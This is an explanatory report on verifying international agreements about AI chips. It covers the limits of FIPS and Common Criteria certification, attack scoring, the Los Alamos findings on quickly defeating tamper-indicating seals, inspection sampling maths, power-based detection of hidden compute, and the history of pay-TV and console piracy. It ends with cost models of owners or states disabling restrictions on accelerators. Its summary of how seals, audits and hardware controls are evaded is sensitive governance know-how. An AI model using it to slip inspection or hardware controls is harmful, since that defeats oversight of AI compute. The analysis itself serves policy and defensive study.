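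A count in April 2025 found only four level 4 products, all from IBM and Private Machines. The certificates active at the time included two for IBM's 4769, one for its 4770 and one for the ENFORCER R1, a stand-alone box from Private Machines. None of these four certificates is still active. The ENFORCER R1's expired on 23 May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, an entry in a public certificate database. The 4770's expired on 21 September, the date given in NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). NIST retired all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates that day, and government agencies may now use modules with those certificates only in existing systems.

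The certificates expired on schedule, and the hardware is no weaker than before. But replacements are slow to arrive. On 30 November 2026, two versions of the 4770 were still under review for FIPS 140-3. Private Machines' next model, the ENFORCER R2, was waiting for review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It isn't among the 172 modules that NIST named in November 2026, though that list leaves out nine others. The R2 may have passed or dropped out, or it may be one of the nine, so the number of current level 4 products could be zero.

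Level 3 modules are easier to find. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* announces one of them.

Even a level 4 certificate has a narrow scope. IBM lists the 4770 as level 4 in every area that applies, but "mitigation of other attacks", the area that includes power analysis, is marked as not applicable. The certificate also covers only fixed configurations, so an owner who installs an urgent firmware fix is running an uncertified configuration until a laboratory has checked it. NIST (2025) states on its certificates that "no reliability test has been performed" and that it gives no warranty.

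### Scoring an attack on a smartcard

The Common Criteria method is meant to estimate how much effort a successful attack would take, which a FIPS level doesn't indicate. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the current points table.

The laboratory scores each attack twice. Identification means developing the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another device, on the assumption that a different attacker follows written instructions from the first. The sum of the two scores determines the rating:

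- 16 to 20 points: the device resists attackers with "basic" potential.
- 21 to 24 points: "enhanced-basic".
- 25 to 30 points: "moderate".
- 31 points or more: "high", which the strictest smartcard evaluations require.

The table applies ENISA's points to Ledger Donjon's laser attack on Tangem's cryptocurrency cards. The development time, the number of cards and the skill needed to repeat the attack are assumptions.

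| Factor | Points available (identification / exploitation) | Tangem attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–6 / 0–10 | More than a month to develop, two hours to repeat | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise | 0–7 / 0–6 | Expert to develop, trained operator to repeat | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0–9 / 0–5 | Public information only | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0–3 / 0–6 | 10 to 29 cards to develop, fewer than 10 to repeat | 1 + 0 |
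| Equipment | 0–7 / 0–8 | Laser workstation | 3 + 4 |
| Special test samples | 0–9 / none | None | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **14 + 9 = 23** |

A score of 23 puts the card in the "enhanced-basic" band. A more generous scorer could assume more than four months of development (1 extra point), an expert for every repetition (2 points) and equipment in the most expensive class (4 points). These changes would raise the score to 30, still one point short of "high".

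This score covers the whole card, including Tangem's software. The Samsung chip's certificate may still be justified, because laboratories certify chips on the condition that the software follows the chipmaker's guidance.

The seven-point spread also shows how much depends on judgement. The maker can challenge the laboratory's score, and the certification body decides if the two can't agree. Outsiders can rarely check the result. ENISA refers readers who want detailed examples to the certification bodies. *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, an early set of public examples presented by Schröder, used theoretical designs to protect the makers' secrets.

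Scores can also fall over time, because inventing a new technique stops earning points from a date set by the certification body. If the attack extracts a master key that all the devices share, exploitation earns no points. The Tangem attack would then have scored 14, too low for any rating.

Smartcard scores don't apply directly to larger devices. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) has separate rules for HSMs, smart meters and tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours.

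### Certified terminals and a paperclip

The payment industry scores attacks on shop terminals in a similar way, but with several thresholds, which come from version 4 of PCI SSC's terminal requirements (2013).

| Attack on the terminal | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a key that protects PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Inserting a device that records PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Tampering with the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |

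PCI SSC has its own points table, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the 31 points for smartcards. It also sets a separate minimum for exploitation, which is a good idea because otherwise a device could pass because an attack is hard to develop, even if anyone could easily repeat it afterwards.

The chip-card reader, which has the lowest threshold, had already proved a weak point. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson attacked two certified terminals common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The attacks required time alone with a terminal, basic technical skills and cheap parts, including a paperclip for the Ingenico. They allowed an attacker to record PINs and card details as customers paid, which is enough to make a counterfeit magnetic-stripe card.

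The terminals' tamper sensors mostly worked as intended and protected the terminals' own keys. But the PIN and card details also travelled unencrypted between the terminal and the customer's card, along a line that the sensors didn't cover properly. Although each protection did its own job, nobody had made sure that together they protected the PIN.

The industry described the Ingenico as "Common Criteria Evaluated", but the researchers found that the British certification body had never certified it and that the evaluation report was secret. They blamed the incentives of laboratories and banks. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that finds too many faults may lose business to a more lenient one. The banks that accepted the certificates could often pass the cost of fraud on to shops and customers.

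Murdoch, Bond and Anderson examined the same problem in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012). They traced bank certification back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, and argued that closed schemes and gaps between standards had let insecure products through. The terminals are an example. Publishing the evaluation reports would help, because outsiders could at least see which parts of a device the laboratory had tested.

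### The case for certification

Few buyers could test a chip better than a certification laboratory can. The laboratory gets the maker's design documents and can ask for special samples with some defences switched off, which help it find weak spots quickly. ENISA expects the laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip. Most banks lack both the access and the skills for this work.

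Certification also spreads knowledge of attacks. Makers, laboratories and certification bodies jointly maintain a catalogue of attack methods, and every smartcard evaluation has to consider all of them. When one laboratory learns of a new attack, later products from every maker have to withstand it. Uncertified chips are often easier to attack. Contestants broke Raspberry Pi's uncertified RP2350 within five months, some of them with inexpensive voltage equipment, while the EUCLEAK attack on Infineon's certified chips took two years to develop. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the RP2350 costs about a dollar and there was a prize for breaking it, but the difference is in the expected direction.

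EUCLEAK also shows the limits of repeated testing. About 80 evaluations missed the flaw. At ENISA's guideline of one to three person-months each, they would add up to 7 to 20 person-years of testing. But if every laboratory assumed that Infineon's method was safe, later evaluations were hardly more likely to find the flaw than the first.

A certificate is good evidence that a device resists the attacks known when the laboratory tested it, but much weaker evidence that it resists new ones.

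### Patient states and large fleets

No scheme measures what a state could do with years to prepare. The longest category on ENISA's time scale is "more than four months", which adds only one more point for identification than "more than a month". Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a device, so they may use the longest category only when they can soundly extrapolate from their measurements.

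Suppose a state needs ten years, several kinds of expert and several very expensive machines to develop an attack. Identification would score 6 + 7 + 7 = 20 points. If an expert could then repeat the attack in less than a week with one of those machines, exploitation would add 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, for a total of 34. A device with this weakness would pass at the highest level and receive the same certificate as a device that nobody could break. That may be acceptable for a bank card, but not for a device meant to constrain a government.

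The schemes also don't measure the effort of repeating an attack across thousands of devices. The exploitation score covers one repetition, and any time between an hour and a day gets the same 3 points. Attacking 1,000 devices would take 2,000 hours at 2 hours each and 20,000 hours at 20 hours each, but both attacks get the same score.

Some of the scoring rules also assume an honest owner. In ENISA's example, an operator cancels a card's keys within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week counts as "not practical". Cancellation wouldn't stop an owner who attacks their own card, because they wouldn't report it lost.

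The rule on samples makes a similar assumption. If a maker builds 100,000 devices, an attack that takes 2,000 of them to develop counts as not practical, and the device gets the highest rating against it. That is reasonable if the attacker is a thief, but an owner with 50,000 of the devices could use up 2,000 and still have 96% of them.

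## Seals, inspection and the odds of catching tampering

An owner with a large fleet has plenty of devices to practise tampering with, but an inspector also has more chances to find an altered one. Nuclear inspectors have relied on detecting tampering for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, can't stop a government from opening a container on its own territory, so it seals the container and returns later to see whether anyone has opened it.

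### How seals record an opening

*Material Sealing and Monitoring*, a Sandia National Laboratories briefing (Hymel, 2014), stresses that a seal isn't a lock. A thin wire is enough if nobody can cut it and then hide the cut.

The IAEA has used its metal seal since the 1960s. An inspector loops a wire around the item and snaps a copper cap shut over the ends. The inside of the cap has unique markings, which a counterfeit would have to reproduce. To check the seal, the inspector cuts the wire and takes it and the cap to Vienna. The agency is gradually switching to a seal that inspectors can check on the spot by comparing new photographs with three taken at installation. Wagman reports in *Small device, big effect* that the agency verified over 17,000 seals without electronics in 2021.

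The COBRA seal uses a loop of many optical fibres. Closing the seal pushes a blade into the bundle and cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent through the loop then makes a unique pattern, which the inspector photographs and compares with the pattern at the next visit. The IAEA typically uses these seals together with metal ones.

Electronic seals monitor a fibre loop continuously on battery power. Hymel describes a Sandia design with a loop of up to 50 metres, a clock, a battery that lasts at least five years and sensors that detect tampering with the seal itself. The seal signs its messages cryptographically and can send them by radio, so inspectors don't have to wait until their next visit to learn when someone opened the loop.

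A tamper-indicating enclosure applies the idea of a seal to a whole case. Some are made of brittle glass or ceramic, which breaks into pieces that are hard to reassemble. A PUF cover can also serve as one, because drilling into it changes its key. The IAEA keeps its surveillance cameras in tamper-indicating housings and protects their images cryptographically.

Inspectors combine seals with cameras and records. The records list what was in a container when the inspector sealed it, so if the seal is intact, nobody needs to measure the contents again. The cameras show what people did nearby. Reviewing the images takes a lot of time, so the IAEA has approved software to help with it at seven Canadian facilities, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

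AI accelerators would be harder to seal than nuclear waste, because they break down. If each of 100,000 accelerators had its own seal and 5% needed repair every year, staff would have to break about 14 seals a day. Someone would have to watch each repair, or at least record it.

### The Los Alamos studies

A seal is only useful if inspectors notice when someone has tampered with it. Defeating a seal means removing it and then resealing the item, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing seals. Its early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all 79 kinds it examined. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported the same result for 244 kinds.

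The table gives the results for the fastest attack on each kind. They assume one well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Expensive seals were hardly better, as each extra dollar in price added about 0.3 seconds to the time an attack took. About 19% of the 244 kinds of seal had a role in nuclear safeguards, according to the team's slides, *cargo security issues 2006* (2020).

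The evidence that every seal failed rests mostly on judgement. The team tried only 14% of its 393 attacks on real users or inspectors, half of those in rigorous blind tests. For another 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced users that the attack would work, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. Some of the attacks might fail in front of an alert inspector, but it is still worrying that the seals' own users found so many of them convincing.

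Johnston reports simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and feasible but harder ones for another 27%. Most of the simple ones change how people install and inspect the seal, rather than the seal itself. He recommends letting inspectors practise on seals that have been attacked, so they know what to look for.

He also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores secret information from the start and erases it when someone opens the container, much as an HSM erases its keys. An ordinary seal has to preserve the signs of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to remove them. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) describes a prototype with less than $8 of parts. It displays a code that changes over time, and opening the container erases all the future codes. An inspector who only pretends to check the seal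 won't know the right code either. Even so, Johnston expects people will always find ways to defeat seals.

### One seal in a laboratory, thousands in a data centre

Petrie and Aarne accept that people can apparently break some older seals, but doubt that an owner could do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection. The seals themselves wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since at the median figures one person could defeat 10,000 identical seals in about 120 hours with about $900 of supplies. The owner would have more difficulty altering the devices behind the seals while avoiding cameras and keeping the staff quiet.

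The more devices an owner opens, the more likely the tampering is to be discovered. If each opening has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being exposed, through a camera, a clumsy repair or a talkative employee, an owner who opens ten devices has a 99% chance of going undetected, while one who opens 10,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

That calculation assumes that the cameras and witnesses are outside the owner's control. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, urge planners to recognise how much domestic safeguards differ from international ones. In domestic safeguards, the government and a facility's managers usually both want to catch a thief. In an international inspection, they are the suspects, and they may control the building, its power supply and the people who work there.

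### The sampling formula

Inspectors can't examine every device in a large fleet, so they choose some at random. Let f be the fraction of devices that the owner has altered, and q the chance that an inspector who examines an altered device notices. A randomly chosen device then exposes the owner with probability qf, and fails to with probability 1 − qf. The chance that n devices all fail to expose the owner is (1 − qf)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one detection is about

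P = 1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ

This is approximate because inspectors won't pick the same device twice, but the error is tiny if the sample is a small part of the fleet. The table shows the result for a sample of 300 from a fleet of 100,000.

| Altered devices | f | Chance of detection, q = 1 | Chance of detection, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% |

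For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors need to sample about 3 / (qf) devices. That is 300 devices if f is 1% and q is 1, or 600 if q is 0.5. The number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so sampling is attractive for very large fleets. Repeated visits also improve the odds. With 100 altered devices and q = 1, a single visit has a 26% chance of detection, while twelve monthly visits have a combined chance of 97% if the alterations stay in place.

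The least certain number is q. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends inspecting critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, which should find more tampering than a glance at a seal would. The formula also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of noticing each altered device, but an owner would probably use the same method on all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that inspectors can always recognise the method and a 50% chance that they never can. The average q is 0.5, but the chance of detection with 1,000 altered devices is only about 48%, compared with 78% if the chances were independent. Examining more devices can't raise it above 50%, so inspectors would do better to spend some of their budget trying to defeat their own seals.

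Honest owners will have some broken seals too. If accidents damage 1% of seals, a sample of 300 will contain three damaged seals on average. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests responding to ambiguous signs in stages, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations. This is sensible, but it gives a guilty owner time to invent an explanation.

### Missing devices and announced visits

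Sampling can't find a device that isn't on the inspectors' list. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, distinguishes correctness (the known chips are doing what their owner declared) from completeness (inspectors know about all the chips). Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators, moves 1,000 to a secret site and declares the other 99,000. Inspectors could examine every declared device and find nothing wrong.

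They can avoid this by choosing serial numbers from the maker's sales records instead of the owner's list. A sample of 300 would then have the same 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 missing accelerators, which the owner couldn't produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes such checks from manufacture until destruction, though it warns that existing chips would be a challenge. The records also have to include every chip the factory made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore includes inventory audits at chip factories, and estimates that factory inspections could be ready in under a year. An owner could still claim that missing chips had failed and been scrapped, unless the rules require owners to hand over failed chips.

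Inspectors can also look for hidden chips by their electricity use. Parshall calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A group that size with its own meter would stand out because it runs day and night. The same group would be much harder to spot behind the meter of a factory that already uses a lot of power, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. The method doesn't cover sites that generate their own power off the grid.

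Advance notice also weakens sampling, because the owner can repair or hide altered devices before the inspectors arrive. If an owner with 1,000 altered devices has time to repair or hide 900 of them, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 26%. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends short-notice visits at random times, with inspectors choosing the devices by their unique identifiers. Electronic seals make a cover-up harder, because the owner would also have to falsify the seals' record of earlier openings.

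### The case for evidence over prevention

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaties on AI chips should aim for tamper evidence, as the IAEA does, rather than unbreakable hardware. He divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs would mostly attack software, which secure boot and signed firmware can in principle prevent. Well-resourced groups outside government could also use side channels and voltage faults. For both groups, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. States could open and edit chips in specialised laboratories, and no hardware is sure to stop them. But Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one, so the aim should be to ensure that such attacks leave evidence.

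There are practical reasons to agree. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now but hardware off-switches as still needing research. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and quicker to build because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues add that most tamper-evident measures wouldn't weaken the inspected side's security, which should make them easier to accept.

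False alarms are also less expensive with seals than with hardware that destroys itself. If 0.1% of 100,000 accelerators destroyed themselves by accident each year, at $30,000 each, the owner would lose $3 million a year. A seal that breaks by accident takes up an inspector's time and has to be explained.

Ansari's claim that physical attacks don't scale is the weak point. It is reasonable for editing circuits with a focused ion beam, but some attacks, such as DDRop and the laser attack on Tangem cards, are much cheaper to repeat. Harack and colleagues also warn that tamper evidence is very hard to achieve against a state willing to spend enough time and money on defeating it.

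### When one device is enough

Random sampling works when cheating requires many altered devices. If one is enough, inspecting 300 devices in a fleet of 100,000 gives a 0.3% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to examine 95,000 devices, even if they never missed an alteration.

An owner who opens one accelerator and steals its attestation key can use the key to sign false reports for many machines. The owner might then report the opened accelerator as broken and throw it away. Inspectors could demand to see every discarded device, and a verifier could watch for machines that share a key. Both checks cover the whole fleet, so they don't depend on inspectors happening to pick the opened accelerator.

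### When the owner no longer minds being caught

On 12 December 2002, North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart its nuclear facilities at Nyongbyon, which it had frozen under a 1994 agreement with the United States. The IAEA (2002) reported that on 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at a reactor there and interfered with the cameras. A second IAEA (2002) statement reported that within three days it had done the same at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. The last inspectors took the cut seals with them when they left, and the IAEA could no longer monitor the nuclear material.

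The evidence of tampering was very clear, but it didn't stop North Korea. Seals also lose their value if inspectors can't return to check them. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that in February it had stopped all on-the-ground verification in Iran.

Evidence of tampering can still warn other countries, and the warning is most useful if the owner needs a long time to exploit the breach. The IAEA therefore inspects most often where a state could obtain weapons material soonest. Other countries would get much less warning with an AI accelerator, because it could be ready for forbidden work as soon as the owner had removed its restrictions.

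Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence enough to check what an owner has done, but not to guarantee what the owner will do. To get that guarantee, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can get past the restrictions.

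## The record and cost of enforcing rules on a device's owner

Companies have tried for decades to build devices that prevent their owners from breaking the companies' rules. Satellite broadcasters, console makers and printer makers couldn't send inspectors into customers' homes to look for broken seals, so they relied on the hardware. Many customers tried to defeat the protections, and so did businesses that hoped to profit.

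### Pay television, from shared keys to custom chips

A satellite broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everyone in range. In the systems of the early 1990s, a set-top box unscrambled the picture with a key that changed every few seconds, called the control word. The box got each control word from the subscriber's smartcard. Anderson gives the calculation in *Copyright and DRM* (2020), another chapter of his textbook:

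control word = MAC(K; messages)

The messages arrive with the broadcast. A message authentication code (MAC) is a calculation whose result nobody can predict without the key. The master key, K, was the same in every card, so pirates needed to extract it only once.

When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster could send a message to switch off their card. But it could send only about ten messages a second, so renewing five million subscriptions one by one would have taken nearly six days. Broadcasters therefore left cards working by default and mostly sent messages to those they wanted to switch off. Some customers used blockers to keep these messages from reaching their cards, so they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching.

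Others shared control words, which were the same for every viewer. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes a common system that used 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or about 22 kilobytes for a two-hour film. Someone with a genuine card could post the control words online, and other people could use them to unscramble a recording of the film. This was only a minor nuisance to broadcasters, because few viewers wanted to connect a computer to their set-top box.

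Forged cards did more damage. Some early attackers were students in Germany who wanted to watch *Star Trek*. British satellite television began encrypting it in 1993, and nobody in Germany could buy it legally. Others were businesses in Ireland and Canada, where selling forged cards was still legal. One group didn't need to attack a card, because somebody had bought a second-hand PC and recovered a broadcaster's deleted master keys from its disk.

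Whenever broadcasters issued a new card, pirates sold copies within months. According to *Copyright and DRM*, forged cards were costing Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, 5% of its revenue by mid-1995. Sellers in Dublin mailed most of the forgeries to customers.

Replacing cards was expensive because each one cost several dollars, while a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month. At $5 a card, replacing five million would cost $25 million. The pirate Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card. At those prices, each round of replacement and reverse-engineering would cost the broadcaster more than 200 times as much as the pirate.

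Broadcasters therefore looked for ways to block pirate cards without replacing the genuine ones. One way was to broadcast small programs for the cards to run. Pirate cards were imperfect copies, so a well-chosen program gave a different result on them and produced a wrong control word. Kuhn found that these programs worked against pirate cards for only a few days.

The American broadcaster DirecTV fought a longer contest over its H card, which it supplied from late 1996 to early 1999. Pirates reprogrammed genuine H cards to unlock every channel, a package worth more than $200 a month according to Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back*. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the main moves:

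1. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched the cards for pirate software and damaged it.
2. Pirates made their cards read-only, so the program could no longer change them.
3. DirecTV added a few bytes of data to the cards and reprogrammed its receivers to reject any card without them. Pirates had to add the data by hand or make their cards writable again.
4. DirecTV repeated this until it had made 63 updates. Pirates eventually realised that the bytes formed a program.
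5. On 21 January 2001, DirecTV used the program to write an endless loop into a part of the memory that can be written only once.

DirecTV's last move permanently disabled thousands of hacked cards. In Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, a company spokesman called it "by far our most successful effort". But it didn't affect pirates who used a PC to imitate a card, and hacked versions of DirecTV's next card were already on sale. Dozens of websites were soon selling ways around the attack, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. DirecTV later replaced its cards again and hoped some pirates would become customers (Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*).

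Card makers eventually built secret encryption methods into the chip's circuits. Pirates could no longer just copy a card's memory and had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates. Only a handful of laboratories could do this. The industry hired many of them as consultants and kept watch on the rest.

Sky also pursued Cary himself. Its consultants placed a spy in his Dublin sales office, and the company brought a private prosecution when the British authorities declined to act. After he absconded from an open prison, Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand. *Tamper Resistance* credits much of the industry's improvement to legal action of this kind.

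The cards served their commercial purpose, although pirates repeatedly broke them. A broadcaster that loses 5% of its revenue to piracy still collects the rest, and some of the pirates' customers would never have paid full price. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2015) argues that piracy can't be eliminated but can be kept at a tolerable level, just as credit card networks kept fraud below 0.1% despite using insecure magnetic stripes.

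### Limiting what one broken card gives away

Kuhn concluded that pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they could make a million dollars by doing so. He considered the smartcards of the time unsuitable for storing secrets shared by a whole network, and proposed giving each card a different mixture of keys.

His example has 300 keys in ten rows of 30, and each card holds one key from every row. After pirates open some cards, the broadcaster stops using the keys in them and sends new secrets under the remaining ones. A genuine card still works unless the pirates have all ten of its keys. If they open C cards with randomly chosen keys, the expected share of genuine cards that need replacing is

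(1 − (1 − 1/30)ᶜ)¹⁰

For 20 opened cards this is 0.08%, or about 4,200 of five million cards. For 60 it is about 25%. The scheme therefore works well against pirates who can open only a few cards, but much less well against anyone who can open dozens.

The European system Eurocrypt went further by giving every card its own key, along with keys it shared with successively larger groups of cards. The broadcaster could shut out one card and send the other ten million a new master key in fewer than 50 messages, which would take about five seconds at ten a second. Pirates could still extract a card's secrets, but copies of that card would stop working once the broadcaster identified it.

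### The Xbox One

Console makers often sell consoles cheaply and earn the money back from games. To protect that income, they build consoles that run only software they have signed. The people who attack these consoles include hobbyists, players who want free games and businesses that sell modification kits.

In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's work on the Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. At the time of the talk, the Xbox One had been on sale for nearly six years, and nobody had publicly cracked it.

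The Xbox One relies on secure boot, and its design reveals very little to outsiders about what happens during start-up. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that it took more than 12 years for anyone to hack the console properly.

Markus Gaasedelen presented the successful attack, called Bliss, at a conference in March 2026. It requires possession of the console and two precisely timed voltage disturbances in succession. Gaasedelen first had to build new tools to observe the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the search for the right timing at about 100,000 to several million restarts. At one restart a second, a million would take nearly 12 days.

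The Xbox One attack gives control from the earliest stage of start-up, and Microsoft can't fix existing consoles because the flawed start-up program is part of the chip. Schneier (2026) called the attack an impressive feat in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*. However, it works only on the original model, and each owner would have to attack their own console. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

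The design was a clear commercial success. When it was broken, Microsoft had been selling the next generation of Xbox for more than five years, so little income was left to protect. The 12 years without a public breach are slightly weaker evidence of technical strength, because TechSpot describes Bliss only as the first *public* breach, and anyone with a private method would have had reasons to keep it secret.

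### Printer cartridges, meters and reluctant enforcers

Printer makers also sell the machine cheaply and earn the money back from ink. Since 1996 they have put chips in cartridges so that the printer can detect a rival's cartridge. The printer may then print at lower quality or not at all.

The main attackers are rival cartridge makers, who want a share of the ink market and often have the law on their side. Lexmark sued SCC for reverse-engineering its cartridge chip but lost on appeal in 2004. Printer makers therefore couldn't rely on the courts as Sky had. The protection lasts only until a rival copies the chip successfully, because that rival can then sell cartridges to every owner of that printer.

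That can still be long enough. Sony used a similar chip to control accessories for the PlayStation 2, released in 2000, and rival makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up. Cartridge chips have evidently been worth their cost to printer makers, who have since added expiry dates and regional restrictions. Companies in other industries have copied the idea, including a fridge maker that uses it to sell water filters.

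Prepaid electricity shows how to limit the damage when a device is worth stealing. Anderson explained in his talk on tamper-resistant hardware that the electricity authority had to stop local vendors from selling credit and keeping the cash. Each vending machine therefore had a tamper-resistant counter that let it sell only a fixed amount before the vendor had to settle up, so a thief could sell only the remaining credit.

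All these companies were protecting their own income. DVD player manufacturers, by contrast, had to enforce a rule for the film studios, and this worked badly. The studios wanted players to reject discs sold in other parts of the world, but customers preferred players that let them turn the restriction off. According to *Copyright and DRM*, every manufacturer wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market. That would please customers while a competitor took the studios' complaints. A chipmaker enforcing a government's rules on its own customers could have a similar incentive.

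### The cost of breaking a whole fleet

The Xbox One held up better than the early pay-television cards partly because a break opened only one console. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let F be the cost of finding an attack, c the cost of repeating it on one device, and n the number of devices. The total cost is

C(n) = F + n·c

Suppose an attack on AI accelerators costs $10 million to develop and $5,000 to repeat on each one (these figures are invented). Breaking 100,000 accelerators would then cost $510 million, or $5,100 each. If an accelerator costs $30,000, the attack adds 17% to its price, which an owner might well pay to remove a restriction.

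The table varies the assumptions.

| Situation | Devices to break | Cost of repeating | Total cost | Cost per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each device needs its own attack | 100,000 | $5,000 | $510 million | $5,100 |
| All devices share a key | 100,000 | close to zero | about $10 million | about $100 |
| Small fleet | 400 | $5,000 | $12 million | $30,000 |
| Theft of one secret | 1 | $5,000 | about $10 million | about $10 million |

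With a shared key, the attack adds only 0.3% to the price of each accelerator. With separate keys, an owner of fewer than 400 accelerators would pay more per device for the attack than for the accelerator itself, unless someone else had already developed the attack and was willing to sell it.

For a large fleet, the cost of repeating an attack matters far more than the cost of finding it. Doubling the cost of finding the attack would raise the total cost of breaking 100,000 devices by 2%, while doubling the cost of repeating it would nearly double the total.

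The pay-television figures fit the model. If Cary sold 10,000 forged cards that cost $10 each to make (both invented numbers), the $105,000 of reverse engineering would bring the cost to $20.50 a card, or about one month's subscription. Custom circuits raised both costs, because pirates had to reverse-engineer a more complicated chip and put more expensive processors in their forgeries. Each change sent over the air made them pay for part of the reverse engineering again.

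DirecTV could do this because its cards were useless without its broadcasts. The owner of an accelerator that can compute without any outside signal does not depend on the enforcer in this way.

For a thief who needs only one device, c hardly matters. Petrie and Aarne point out that one compromised accelerator could be enough to steal a developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The attack in the table is profitable if the weights are worth more than about $10 million to the thief. Giving every device a different key doesn't help if the first device the thief opens holds the weights.

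The model leaves out accidents. If one attempt in ten destroys a $30,000 accelerator, the average cost per successful modification rises from $5,000 to about $8,900, including the failed attempts and ruined chips. A fragile design can therefore discourage an owner even if the attack is cheap.

### Firms, secretive states and open defiance

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who don't mind being seen. A covert adversary also has to consider the cost of being caught:

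expected cost = C(n) + P(n) × L

Here P(n) is the chance that altering n devices leads to exposure, and L is the loss that follows, such as fines or sanctions.

**A firm hiding from its regulator** has a strong reason to alter few devices. In the earlier sampling example, inspectors had a 95% chance of catching an owner who altered 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators. If exposure would cost the firm $1 billion, its expected loss from exposure would be $950 million, on top of $15 million for the attack itself. Altering only ten accelerators would reduce the expected loss from exposure to about $30 million.

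The firm also has to trust everyone involved. Petrie and Aarne expect it to use only a few employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's scheme to cheat emissions tests. They think a firm might prefer a software flaw that it could later claim was an accident. Using the flaw again could also cost almost nothing, so the firm may never need to open an enclosure.

**A state cheating in secret** could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It might also help design the hardware and leave a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can get through. That would reduce the cost of both finding an attack and repeating it. The state would still have to hide the work from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a large operation would be risky.

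A leak of 5% was tolerable for Sky, but 5% of 100,000 accelerators is 5,000. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, less than half that number. Whether an agreement could tolerate such a leak depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

A state openly breaking an agreement has already accepted the consequences, so the second term of the formula no longer deters it. Petrie and Aarne expect that such a state might assign thousands of technical experts to find flaws. It could then set up a production line to disable the restrictions, and nobody could use the courts to stop it, as Sky did with Cary.

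The remaining obstacles are money and time. If each accelerator took a team two hours, 100,000 would take 200,000 team-hours. A hundred teams each working 2,000 hours a year would finish in a year, and a thousand would finish in about five weeks. The price of a new accelerator may be a poor guide to what the state would pay, because other countries could refuse to sell it any more accelerators.

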